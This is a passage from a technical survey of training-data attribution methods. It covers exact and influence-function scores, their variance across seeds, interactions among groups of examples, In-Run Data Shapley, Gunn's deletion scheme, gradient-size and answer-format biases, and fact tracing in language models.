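A window also can't account for anything that happened before it. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The first solved 26 problems and the second 130. Windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 for both models, but their scores cover only the arithmetic blocks, so they can't trace the difference to the pretraining data that caused it.

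### Rankings from different runs

A ranking that predicts one run very well may be almost useless for predicting the next. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used identical blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser or ε_root. The rank correlations between the windows' block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Correlations between runs with different seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

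This doesn't contradict the high LDS values, because each score describes the run that produced it. It does make exact scores much less useful for choosing data for a future model. Averaging over many seeds would help, but the number of runs could be large. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all runs share and independent noise from that run, and scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05. The average over R runs then has a correlation with the shared part of

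√(0.05R / (1 + 0.05(R − 1)))

This is 0.22 for a single run and 0.72 for 20 runs, and it takes about 80 runs to reach 0.9. The estimate is rough, since it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and takes a value from the middle of the reported range, but it suggests that a handful of seeds would not be enough for this model. Other models may behave differently. The runs here used each block only once or a few times, and many of the arithmetic blocks were close substitutes, so small differences between runs could easily change which block mattered.

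### Patterns by family

The scores were more consistent across runs at the level of whole families. The team took the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and divided each family's share of each group by its share of the data. They call this ratio the tail lift, and it would be 1 by chance. Worked examples and primitive facts had a lift of about two or more in both groups for most of the period when the model was learning. Web text had less than a quarter of its expected share. This pattern persisted when the seed, batch size or optimiser changed.

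A high lift at both ends means that a family's blocks have large effects in both directions, not that the family helps overall. To measure a family's overall effect, Lee and colleagues started from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from that family, and trained on the rest for eight epochs. They used three seeds per family, and three more with blocks removed at random.

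| Family removed | Lift among helpful blocks | Lift among harmful blocks | Problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by lift as by the damage caused by removing them, though a perfect match would happen by chance 1 time in 24. The differences from random removal were statistically significant for worked examples and primitive facts, but not for code traces or verbal procedures.

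The collapse after removing worked examples may be partly due to the test's format, which only that family uses. Primitive facts are better evidence, because they share neither the format nor the chained calculations and still came second on both measures. The result for web text is hard to interpret, because removing 3,200 blocks eliminated a whole arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text. Removing that quarter raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, which alone could explain the improvement.

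The experiment is also a poor test of the first-order prediction, which comes from adding up a family's scores. Each family's average score was close to zero and changed sign from one window to another, so the sums did little to predict the collapse. The spread of the scores matched the results of removal, but the derivation of exact scores gives no reason to expect that match.

### Where the error comes from

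Deng and colleagues divide the error of methods that follow the training trajectory into three parts: error from a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, error from approximations in the calculation, and error from small numerical differences introduced by the hardware.

The main mismatch came from treating AdamW as SGD. Correcting for this with AdamW-influence raised the rank correlation with the real effects by between 10% and over 300% in most tests. These percentages can be misleading when the initial correlation is low. In the largest gain, 500%, the correlation for a small image classifier rose from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use.

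The reverse comparison used a small network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. The SGD formula had a correlation of 0.71, and AdamW-influence had 0.05. Each formula therefore works only for the optimiser it describes.

Most of the remaining error came from the linear estimate of how the final parameters change. This error increased with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on small digit classifiers.

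The GPT-2 results reflect both factors, because doubling the number of training texts from 512 to 1,024 also doubled the length of the training run from 48 steps to 96.

| Learning rate | Rank correlation, 48 steps | Rank correlation, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.00005 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

At the lowest learning rate the longer run made little difference, but at the highest it halved the correlation.

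These figures probably exaggerate how quickly exact scores lose accuracy. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with a peak learning rate eight times the highest one in this table, for about three times as many steps, and MAGIC still had an LDS of 0.98. Their test removes random subsets from the whole run, while the table's test removes a single example from one step. But a straight-line prediction should, if anything, be more accurate for single removals. The gap more likely comes from the approximations in AdamW-influence, which for GPT-2 tracks only ten random selections of 512 parameters. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC and say that extending their analysis to it remains open.

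### Estimating the error without retraining

The same analysis gives a way to judge which scores to trust. Let d_t be the change in the parameters at step t that the method predicts from removing one example. The error that step t adds to parameter j is then roughly proportional to

η_t (‖d_t‖² / √v̂_{t,j} + (H_t d_t)_j² / v̂_{t,j})

where v̂ is Adam's corrected second moment. The first term arises because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, and any optimiser would have it. The second arises because Adam squares the gradient. Both terms grow with the square of the displacement, so an example that moves the parameters twice as far produces about four times the error. The examples with the largest predicted effects are therefore often the ones whose predictions are least accurate.

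Adding up these terms over the run estimates the error for each example and needs only one more Hessian-vector product per step. Deng and colleagues compared these estimates with the true errors for 4,992 training examples in each of four tests on small digit classifiers. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89.

The version they tested assumes that later training neither enlarges nor shrinks an error. That assumption is reasonable for a short run with small steps, but it would fail badly in a run like the full pretraining of the 86-million-parameter model, where the sensitivity kept growing.

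### How far ahead to look when choosing data

The trade-off matters for anyone who uses scores to choose data during training. Deng and colleagues draw a batch of candidates at each step, estimate how each would affect the validation loss K steps later, and train on the best ones. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate effect of an example. A larger K covers more of the later effects but adds error to the estimate. The extreme case is to score the data over a full run and then train again from scratch on the selected examples.

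Looking a few steps ahead did at least as well as using the complete run in all four of their settings. In one, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidates and measured its perplexity, a transformed version of the loss (lower is better). Perplexity was 1.89 when they selected data with K = 2 and 1.96 when they used scores from a complete run. It was 2.03 when they used the SGD formula to select data during training, so correcting for the optimiser helped with this task too.

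The best value of K depended on the learning rate. For a small digit classifier, it was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the largest value tested, the best K at the lowest learning rate may be larger.

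## Groups of examples and higher-order terms

Crediting an author or tracing a behaviour to its source usually involves many examples at once. Adding up their first-order scores relies on the straight-line approximation, which treats the examples' effects as additive. In real training they aren't, and the error can be especially large for groups of similar examples.

### Two copies of one example

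Suppose the model is again a single parameter θ that starts at 0, with loss ½(θ − x)² on a value x, but the learning rate is 1. Training takes two steps, each on a copy of x = 1, and the measurement is θ. The first step moves θ to 1, so the second doesn't change it. If we remove one copy, the other still moves θ to 1, but if we remove both, θ stays at 0.

With general data weights, the measurement is

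f(w) = w_1 + w_2 − w_1w_2

The slope with respect to w_1 is 1 − w_2, which is zero at normal training, and the slope with respect to w_2 is also zero there. Both exact scores are therefore zero. They correctly predict no change from removing either copy alone, but they also predict no change from removing both, when the real change is −1.

When data is added, the sum overestimates the effect instead. If we start with neither copy, each slope is 1, so the sum predicts that adding both will bring θ to 2, twice the real value. Koh and colleagues point out that influence functions likewise tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one.

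### Second derivatives with respect to the data weights

The next term of the Taylor series corrects the straight line for curvature. With d = w − **1**,

f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + ∇f(**1**) · d + ½ dᵀ∇²f(**1**) d

The matrix ∇²f has a row and a column for every training example. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which the score of example i changes as the weight of example j rises. The diagonal entries correct the predictions for single removals, and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions between examples. To second order, removing i and j together changes the measurement by the sum of their separate effects plus entry (i, j). For the two copies, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entry is −1, so the second-order prediction is correct for removing one copy and for removing both.

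With three copies, the second-order approximation fails too. All the second derivatives are zero at normal training, because removing any two copies still leaves one, so only the third-order term captures the group's effect. In this model, capturing the effect of c copies requires a term of order c.

The second derivatives in an exact score are taken with respect to the parameters, so they don't supply these interactions. In the two-copy run, the second step erases the effect of the first, so MAGIC's factor I − ηH is 1 − 1 = 0 and the first copy correctly gets a score of zero. But the backward pass doesn't compute how this score would change if the second copy were missing.

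Interactions have two sources, which the earlier two-step run on x = 1 and x = 3 can separate. Its final parameter was 0.1w_1 + 0.3w_2 − 0.01w_1w_2, and its measurement was ½(θ − 2)². The off-diagonal entry is

0.09 × 0.29 + (−1.61) × (−0.01) = 0.026 + 0.016 = 0.042

The first product comes from the curvature of the measurement, and the second from how the two examples interact during training. Removing both examples changes the measurement by +0.704, compared with a first-order prediction of +0.612 and a second-order prediction of +0.700.

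For 300,000 training examples, the full matrix would have 90 billion entries. Predicting the effect of one known group requires only a single number, dᵀ∇²f d, but retraining without the group is simpler and gives the true answer. Higher-order terms are useful mainly for comparing many groups or searching for a group.

### How large the error can be

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies groups using an exact formula for the effect of removing copies of an example in linear regression. The formula depends on the example's leverage h, which measures how strongly the fitted value at that point responds to the point's own label. If there are c copies, each with leverage h, removing them all has 1/(1 − ch) times the effect predicted by summing their influence estimates. In the mean of four values, each value has a leverage of ¼, which is why removing one had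 4/3 of the predicted effect and removing two had twice the predicted effect.

As ch approaches 1, some part of the fit comes to depend only on the copies, and the ratio grows without limit. A Taylor expansion of order k recovers a fraction 1 − (ch)ᵏ of the real effect.

| Combined leverage ch | First order | Second order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 97% |
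| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 67% |

A second-order correction removes almost all of the small error in the top row but leaves most of the large error in the bottom row. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, even in logistic regression. The paper's rescaled version improves the predictions with little extra computation.

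Influence functions can work better on real groups than these formulas suggest. Koh and colleagues got their high rank correlations on groups they had chosen to make influence functions fail. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups that each held 0.25% to 25% of the data. Many of the groups had examples that shared a feature, formed a cluster or were the most influential for one test point. They also tried a natural grouping, by the crowdworker who wrote each example in a language dataset, and the rank correlation with retraining was still fairly high, at 0.77 to 0.86.

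Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good, and they built artificial data on which the influence estimate had the opposite sign to a more accurate approximation. All these models were forms of logistic regression, and they did not determine whether their findings extend to neural networks.

### Finding the most influential group

If scores are additive, finding the ten most influential examples only requires sorting. Otherwise, each group of ten has to be considered separately, and 50,000 examples contain about 3 × 10⁴⁰ such groups. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the general problem as intractable for groups of more than one.

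Hu and colleagues show that sorting examples by their individual effects can fail in linear regression even when those effects are computed exactly. A cluster of similar examples may have modest individual effects but a large joint effect, so sorting overlooks it. The effects of two examples may also cancel, in which case removing both changes the prediction less than removing only one.

An adaptive method removes the top example, refits the model, recalculates the remaining scores and repeats. Hu and colleagues prove that this solves some cases of cancellation for pairs. In all their experiments, which included a small neural network, it also found groups with more influence than those found by one-pass sorting. But it can still miss clusters of copies, such as the pair in the two-copy run, because no single copy scores high enough to be removed first.

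### Why random removals hide the problem

The LDS is usually computed from random subsets, which rarely leave out a whole cluster. If each subset leaves out 1% of the data, both members of a given pair are missing from about one subset in 10,000, so an experiment with 100 subsets will almost certainly miss the pair. If each subset leaves out half the data, both are missing from a quarter of subsets, but a cluster of ten copies is fully removed in only about one subset in 1,000. Interactions between typical pairs also shift the results for all subsets of the same size by similar amounts, which barely affects their ranking. The near-perfect LDS of exact scores in short runs is therefore only weak evidence that the scores are accurate for clusters.

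*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studied when the influences of individual examples add up to the influence of the group. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) cites this work as a reason to expect limited error when examples are removed at random, though not necessarily when the removed examples are closely related. Hu and colleagues caution that, because the LDS predicts each result from a sum of scores, it may favour methods that fit the additive assumption over methods that better describe the data's influence.

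### Corrections for interactions

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order correction to the estimated change in the parameters. It improved the correlation with real group effects in linear models. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, left the parameter estimate alone and expanded the measurement instead. If influence functions predict that removing a group S moves the parameters by δ_S, the estimated change in the measurement is

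∇φ · δ_S + ½ δ_Sᵀ∇²φ δ_S

Since δ_S is a sum over the members of the group, the second term splits into a contribution from each pair of examples. If the test loss curves upwards, a pair's contribution is positive when its two examples push the model in similar directions.

Heo and colleagues tested this on groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, retraining from scratch without each group. The rank correlation between first-order estimates and the retraining results ranged from strong to almost zero. The new term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67, while the 2019 correction was unstable. So the good rankings that Koh and colleagues found for groups do not hold for all neural networks.

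The new term covers only one of the two sources of interaction, the curvature of the measurement. When the measurement is a linear function of the parameters, ∇²φ is zero and so is the correction. This happens in the two-copy run and in Hu and colleagues' regression examples, where the whole error comes from the other source, how the parameters respond to training.

Ignoring interactions can also worsen data selection, because the examples with the best individual scores often resemble each other. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The average test score was 57.3 with additive influence, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the interaction term. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, additive selection scored 19.4, random selection 46.8 and selection with the interaction term 52.7,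 but two methods based only on similarity to the task's texts scored about 58.

A group's total can also be misleading when it is close to zero, since its members may all have weak effects or strong effects that cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the additive estimate tended to have larger errors when scores within a group varied more. They divide the group into clusters and adjust each cluster's contribution, which improved the predictions. However, they measured error against the proximal Bregman response, so the experiments don't show how well the method predicts the results of retraining.

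### In-Run Data Shapley

If a dataset contains two copies of an example and removing either one changes nothing, each has a removal effect of zero, even though together they affected the model. Someone paying the people who wrote them would probably want to split the credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, splits it by averaging the difference an example makes when added to groups of other examples, with every group size weighted equally. If a dataset is worth 1 when it contains at least one of the copies and 0 otherwise, each copy gets ½.

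The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- Null player: an example that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Symmetry: examples that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Linearity: if the measure of success is a sum of several measures, the values add up in the same way.
- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to the total.

These axioms are about fair division and don't require a value to predict the effect of a removal. For example, the two copies get ½ each, although removing just one changes nothing.

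Computing Shapley values directly means retraining on a huge number of subsets. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide the credit within each training step instead and add up the results. At step t, they take the model's actual parameters and ask how the measurement φ, here a validation loss, would change if only some of the batch contributed to the update. To first order, the value of example i at that step is a gradient dot product:

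−η_t ∇φ · ∇ℓ_i

This is the same as TracIn with a checkpoint at every step. The second-order version adds a product of a gradient, a Hessian and another gradient:

(η_t²/2) ∇ℓ_iᵀ ∇²φ Σ_j ∇ℓ_j

The sum runs over the batch, including example i. If the batch contains several copies of an example, this term reduces the credit each copy gets.

For example, if one batch contains both copies of x = 1, θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, the step moves θ to 1 and reduces the measured loss, ½(θ − 1)², from 0.5 to 0.

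| Quantity for one copy | Value |
|---|---|
| First-order In-Run value | −0.5 |
| Second-order In-Run value | −0.25 |
| Exact score | 0 |
| Real change in loss if the copy is removed | +0.125 |

The second-order values of the two copies add up to the actual fall in loss, as the efficiency axiom requires, while the first-order values add up to twice that. But reversing the sign of either value poorly predicts how the loss changes when one copy is removed.

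The method also ignores how an example affects later steps. If the copies came in separate batches with a learning rate of 1, as in the original two-copy run, the first would get all the credit and the second none, even though either alone would have been enough.

Its main advantage is speed. In a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients, and ordinary training already computes the inputs and output gradients. On one GPU, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 76.2 examples per second normally, 70.5 when also computing first-order values, and 34.4 when computing second-order values.

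They then trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the texts had second-order values that indicated harm. A model retrained without these texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. This shows that the method found data worth removing, but it doesn't test the values for individual texts. The fast calculation supports SGD but not Adam. It also requires the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also notes.

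### Gunn's scheme for predicting deletions

Gunn's scheme uses terms of any order and doesn't require specifying the group or the measurement in advance. One intended use is to estimate how likely a model would have been to produce a certain output if its training data had included nothing by a particular artist.

Let v_i = 1 − w_i be the share of example i removed, so v = 0 is normal training. The measurement is then a sum of terms of order 0, 1, 2 and so on in v. The first-order coefficients are the negatives of the exact scores, and the second-order ones are half the entries of ∇²f. Storing every coefficient of order r would take nʳ numbers for n examples. Gunn instead stores random projections, which are weighted sums of the coefficients.

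1. Draw k random directions ψ, each a vector of n complex numbers with length 1.
2. For each direction, train the model with v = zψ, where z is a symbol with no numerical value. Every number in the computation becomes a polynomial in z, and the software drops all powers above a chosen order s.
3. Store the trained parameters, which are now polynomials too.
4. To answer a question, apply the measurement to the stored polynomials. The coefficient of zʳ, written q_r, is a projection of all the coefficients of order r.
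5. For a deleted set D, add up the complex conjugates of the entries of ψ that belong to D, and call the sum a. The estimate of the order-r term is the average of q_r aʳ over the k directions, multiplied by the binomial coefficient C(n + r − 1, r). Adding the terms for r = 0 to s gives the prediction.

In the two-copy run, the first step gives θ_1 = 1 − ψ_1z and the second gives

θ_2 = 1 − ψ_1ψ_2z²

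The coefficient of z is zero because both exact scores are zero, and the coefficient of z² contains the interaction. When both copies are deleted, the average of −ψ_1ψ_2a² over random directions is −1/3. Multiplying this by the binomial coefficient, 3, gives a predicted change of −1, which is correct. When only one copy is deleted, the average is zero, so the predicted change is zero, which is also correct.

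The directions have to be complex so that unrelated terms cancel. Suppose only v_1² has a coefficient and the question is about deleting example 2. With real directions, the estimate would involve the average of ψ_1²ψ_2², which is positive, and would wrongly predict an effect. With complex directions, the conjugate gives the product a random angle, and it averages to zero. (For the formal guarantee, Gunn averages the estimates in blocks and takes the median of the blocks, which limits the effect of extreme values.)

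To get an error proportional to ε with a failure probability of at most δ, the scheme needs about log(1/δ)/ε² times the computation of normal training, up to smaller factors. Storage and the computation needed to evaluate the model for each prediction grow by the same multiple. Halving the error takes about four times the computation. The constants in the proof are large. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires more than 60,000 training runs on polynomials. MAGIC needs only a few training runs' worth of computation per measurement, but it provides only first-order terms.

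The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Gunn calls stability. For each order r, take the square root of the sum of the squares of all the coefficients, ‖T_r‖. Stability requires a function α such that, for every positive B and every r from 1 upwards,

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

The coefficients must therefore shrink faster than any exponential as the order rises. The error for deleting d examples is then at most ε · α(4√d).

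This bound can grow very quickly with the size of the group. If the two-copy run had ten copies instead, α(4√10) would be about 55 million, and guaranteeing an error of 0.1 for deleting all ten would take more than 10²⁰ training runs. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the proof gives no practical guarantee for such a cluster.

Gunn calls the supporting experiments "extremely minimal". Gunn trained microgpt, a tiny language model, for 1,000 steps on a list of names, with one name per batch. Gunn replaced one of the model's activation functions with a smoother one and set the constant inside Adam's square root to 10⁻³, much higher than in most of the MAGIC experiments. The estimated size of the coefficients did fall faster than exponentially, up to order 100.

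In the deletion test, Gunn removed all 18 names containing the letter x and measured the loss on the name "max". Because the removed names are related, this is a more relevant test than removing a random subset. With 500 directions, the second- and third-order predictions were more accurate than the first-order one. But this was one measurement on one group, and Gunn did not test how stability changes with model or dataset size. Even in this experiment, the preparation took 500 training runs on polynomials, so anyone with only a few hundred groups to test would do better to retrain without each one.

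## What a high score does and does not say about an example

A high attribution score can mean that an example changed the measurement in one particular training run, that it would do so in most runs, that it contains the relevant content, or that it is good training data. An exact score that passes the retraining test supports only the claim about one run. The other three claims need evidence of their own. ("High" here means a large effect in the desired direction, whichever sign a paper gives it.)

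### Large gradients

Approximate scores may not even support the claim about one run, because a plain gradient dot product can be high simply because the training example has a large gradient. If g is the gradient of the measurement and g_i is the gradient of example i, then

g · g_i = ‖g‖ ‖g_i‖ cos α

where ‖g‖ is the size of g and α is the angle between the two gradients. Doubling the size of g_i doubles the score. An example with a gradient of size 10 and a cosine of 0.1 therefore outranks one with size 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Putting an inverse Hessian between the gradients doesn't help, since the score is still proportional to ‖g_i‖.

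Under plain SGD, a larger gradient has a larger effect at that step. But Adam divides its steps by the size of past gradients, and many training programs cap unusually large gradients, so the real effect usually grows more slowly than the score.

Text length also affects gradient size. If the gradients of a text's L tokens point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows roughly as √L, and the size of their average shrinks roughly as 1/√L. Summing token losses therefore favours long texts, while averaging them favours short ones. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) summed the losses in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, and their uncorrected dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that answer length affects the size of influence scores in LESS, but they didn't test length themselves.

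The usual remedy is to score examples by cosine instead of dot product, as LESS does. The cosine ignores the size of the effect, so an example that barely changes the model can top the ranking. It can still work better than the dot product. Chang and colleagues gave a language model with eight billion parameters one extra training step on each high-scoring passage. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.04% for passages chosen by dot product and 1.95% for those chosen by cosine, so the large gradients were evidently mostly noise.

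Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *DRIFT* (2026) that the cosine doesn't correct enough for gradient size. They fitted a power law between score and gradient size, |score| ∝ ‖g_i‖^β, and divided each score by ‖g_i‖^β. The cosine is equivalent to setting β to 1, but the fitted values ranged from 0.92 to 2.30 across two models and four subject areas. The next table shows where two useless training examples ranked in a pool of 1.92 million.

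| Response in the training example | Dot product | Cosine | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder saying the answer is still to be determined | Top 0.004% | Top 1.7% | Top 24.6% |
| "Ketchup" followed by random letters | Top 0.037% | Top 2.8% | Top 34.0% |

DRIFT trains on the top 10%, so the cosine would have selected both. After training on each selection, however, the average over eight benchmarks was 39.26 with no correction, 39.98 with the cosine and 40.12 with DRIFT's correction. The 0.14 gain over the cosine is small enough to be noise. DRIFT's correction may also remove real information. The dot product contains one factor of ‖g_i‖, so a β of 2 means that larger gradients are also better aligned with the measurement, in either direction, and DRIFT divides out that alignment too.

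### From one run to most runs

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues took a Bayesian view of this problem, treating a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models the data could have produced. The true effect of removing an example is then a random variable. To estimate its mean and spread, they trained small image classifiers ten times with and without each example and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then used a t-test to check whether the mean effect differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable effect.

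| Training data | New initial parameters in each run | Same initial parameters, new batches |
|---|---|---|
| 150 images of three handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Initial parameters caused more noise than batches. Some pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. They also warn against scores that are too stable. When the initial parameters changed, gradient cosines on the digits had an average p-value of 0.003, although the true effects were mostly indistinguishable from noise.

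A high p-value doesn't show that an example has no effect. The noise estimate also compares models with different initial parameters, so it includes ordinary differences between models that would cancel if each model were compared only with its counterpart with the same initial parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the removal of single examples as "not broken, just noisy", because the resulting shift is so small that detecting it takes many runs.

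Their distributional approach predicts how removing an example would change the distribution of outcomes across training runs. It trains several models on the full data, uses each run's derivative to shift its measurement, and compares the shifted values with the originals. The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. In a test on handwritten digits, the method found training images whose removal would make results vary less between runs with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines an example's influence as how easily a statistical test can distinguish the distributions with and without it.

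Averaging single-run scores over seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom propose, can take many runs. If an example's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ across runs, the average over R runs has a standard error of σ/√R. Making the mean at least twice its standard error takes

R ≥ 4σ²/μ²

If σ is five times μ, that means 100 runs. Exact scores take three to five times the computation of ordinary training, so the total is equivalent to 300 to 500 ordinary training runs. This total covers the scores of every training example for one measurement.

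Averaging takes far fewer runs when the rankings already agree. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned language models on harmful advice and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds. At a correlation of 0.8, scores from one run would have a correlation of 0.89 with the part shared across seeds, and the average of five runs would have a correlation of 0.98. The same formula gave about 80 runs for Lee and colleagues' pretraining experiment, where rankings barely transferred between seeds. But scores that agree across seeds can still be inaccurate. A score that depended only on the wording of an example would agree perfectly across seeds, and averaging would not reduce that bias.

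Conclusions about groups of examples can be stable across training runs even when individual ranks are not. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 118 passages that animal-welfare advocates had added to Wikipedia. They mixed these with 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, fine-tuned a small language model on them in five different orders, and computed exact scores each time. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages were all advocates' edits in every run. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were advocates' edits, about as many as expected by chance. Yet the most consistent individual passages they list made the top ten in only three or four of the five runs. The scores passed the retraining test perfectly in every run, so passing that test does not show that individual ranks will stay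 the same from run to run.

### Answer format

Kim and colleagues tested the common assumption that a high-scoring example covers the same subject or skill as the test question by varying subject and answer format separately. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks, including general knowledge, school mathematics and code, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, options A to D, and JSON. For each of the 35 combinations, they computed the gradients of 64 examples, using only the answer tokens. They left out the parameters that represent individual words, so shared vocabulary could not directly make the gradients similar.

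They then averaged the cosines between examples from different datasets and corrected for noise within each dataset. Datasets with similar answer formats but different subjects had a similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero, no higher than unrelated datasets. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining onwards.

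The examples that LESS selected from its candidate pool lean the same way.

| Target test | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection | Implied share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | Worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDi QA, questions in many languages | A short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

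The bias looks smaller for MMLU in the last column, which is the product of the two before it. About 97% of the examples selected for MMLU were not in the target's format, so format can't be the whole explanation there.

A preference for matching formats isn't necessarily an error. If the measurement is the loss on the answer "B", training on other single-letter answers may well lower it. A high score can then be correct about this effect but give little information about whether the example covers the question's subject. Kim and colleagues accept that matching formats often improves benchmark results, but they didn't retrain any models. Their experiment also covers only gradient similarity, so it doesn't show how strongly exact scores depend on format.

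### Stating a fact and teaching it

A text can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Chang and colleagues measured this difference with 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The table gives two measures for a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first, and ½ if it always comes second. The other measure is the gain in probability after one extra training step.

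| Sentences | Mean reciprocal rank | Gain in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Chosen by TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the model's confidence more, even compared with sentences known to state it. When Chang and colleagues searched the model's own training data, many of TrackStar's top passages supported a good guess without stating the fact. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

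The extra training step shows which examples would change the finished model, and these may not be the ones that taught it the fact. The model may have learned a common fact early, leaving only a small gradient for it by the end of training. The test also favours gradient methods, since they are designed to predict the effect of such a step. However, influence aligned more closely with factual content in larger models and later in training.

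Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which data a model had learned something from. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the high-scoring examples came from the removed set. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern, and the proportion that did varied with the phenomenon, the model's size and the attribution method. The two models saw their data in different orders, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

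Ordinary fact-finding tests favour BM25 because the question and the source usually share words. *DATE-LM* (2025) broke this link by consistently corrupting the labels in the training data, and attribution methods then found the responsible examples more reliably than BM25. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught models invented facts, which they could have learned only from the fine-tuning data. Two changes raised the share of source documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. One was to count only the highest-scoring tokens in a document. The other was to replace the loss with the negative log-odds. If p is the probability of the correct token,

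∇ log(p/(1 − p)) = ∇ log p / (1 − p)

The gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, and dividing by 1 − p offsets this. That probably helps with facts to which the model already assigns high probability.

### Contrasting right and wrong answers

Measuring the difference between two answers can remove some of the influence of format. First-order scores are linear in the measurement, so an example's score for the difference is its score for one answer minus its score for the other. If the example raises the probability of both answers equally, perhaps because it shares their format, its effect cancels. Sindlinger and colleagues used such differences between correct and incorrect sentences.

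DRIFT applies the idea to the model's own answers. It samples several answers to each validation question, gives correct ones a weight of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and scores training examples against the weighted sum of the answers' gradients. This sum points towards a higher chance of answering correctly. If all the answers had equal weight, their gradients would average out to roughly zero and leave mostly sampling noise, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

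Wang and colleagues tested this by taking two models that had already finished training on the candidate data and training them further on the top 10%. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Data for further training | Olmo3-7B | OpenR1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.17 | 57.23 |
| Random examples | 38.88 | 57.40 |
| BM25 | 39.59 | 57.32 |
| Influence scores for reference answers | 38.73 | 57.85 |
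| DRIFT, correct answers only | 39.59 | 57.87 |
| DRIFT, all answers weighted +1 | 38.86 | 57.75 |
| DRIFT, opposite signs | 40.12 | 58.66 |

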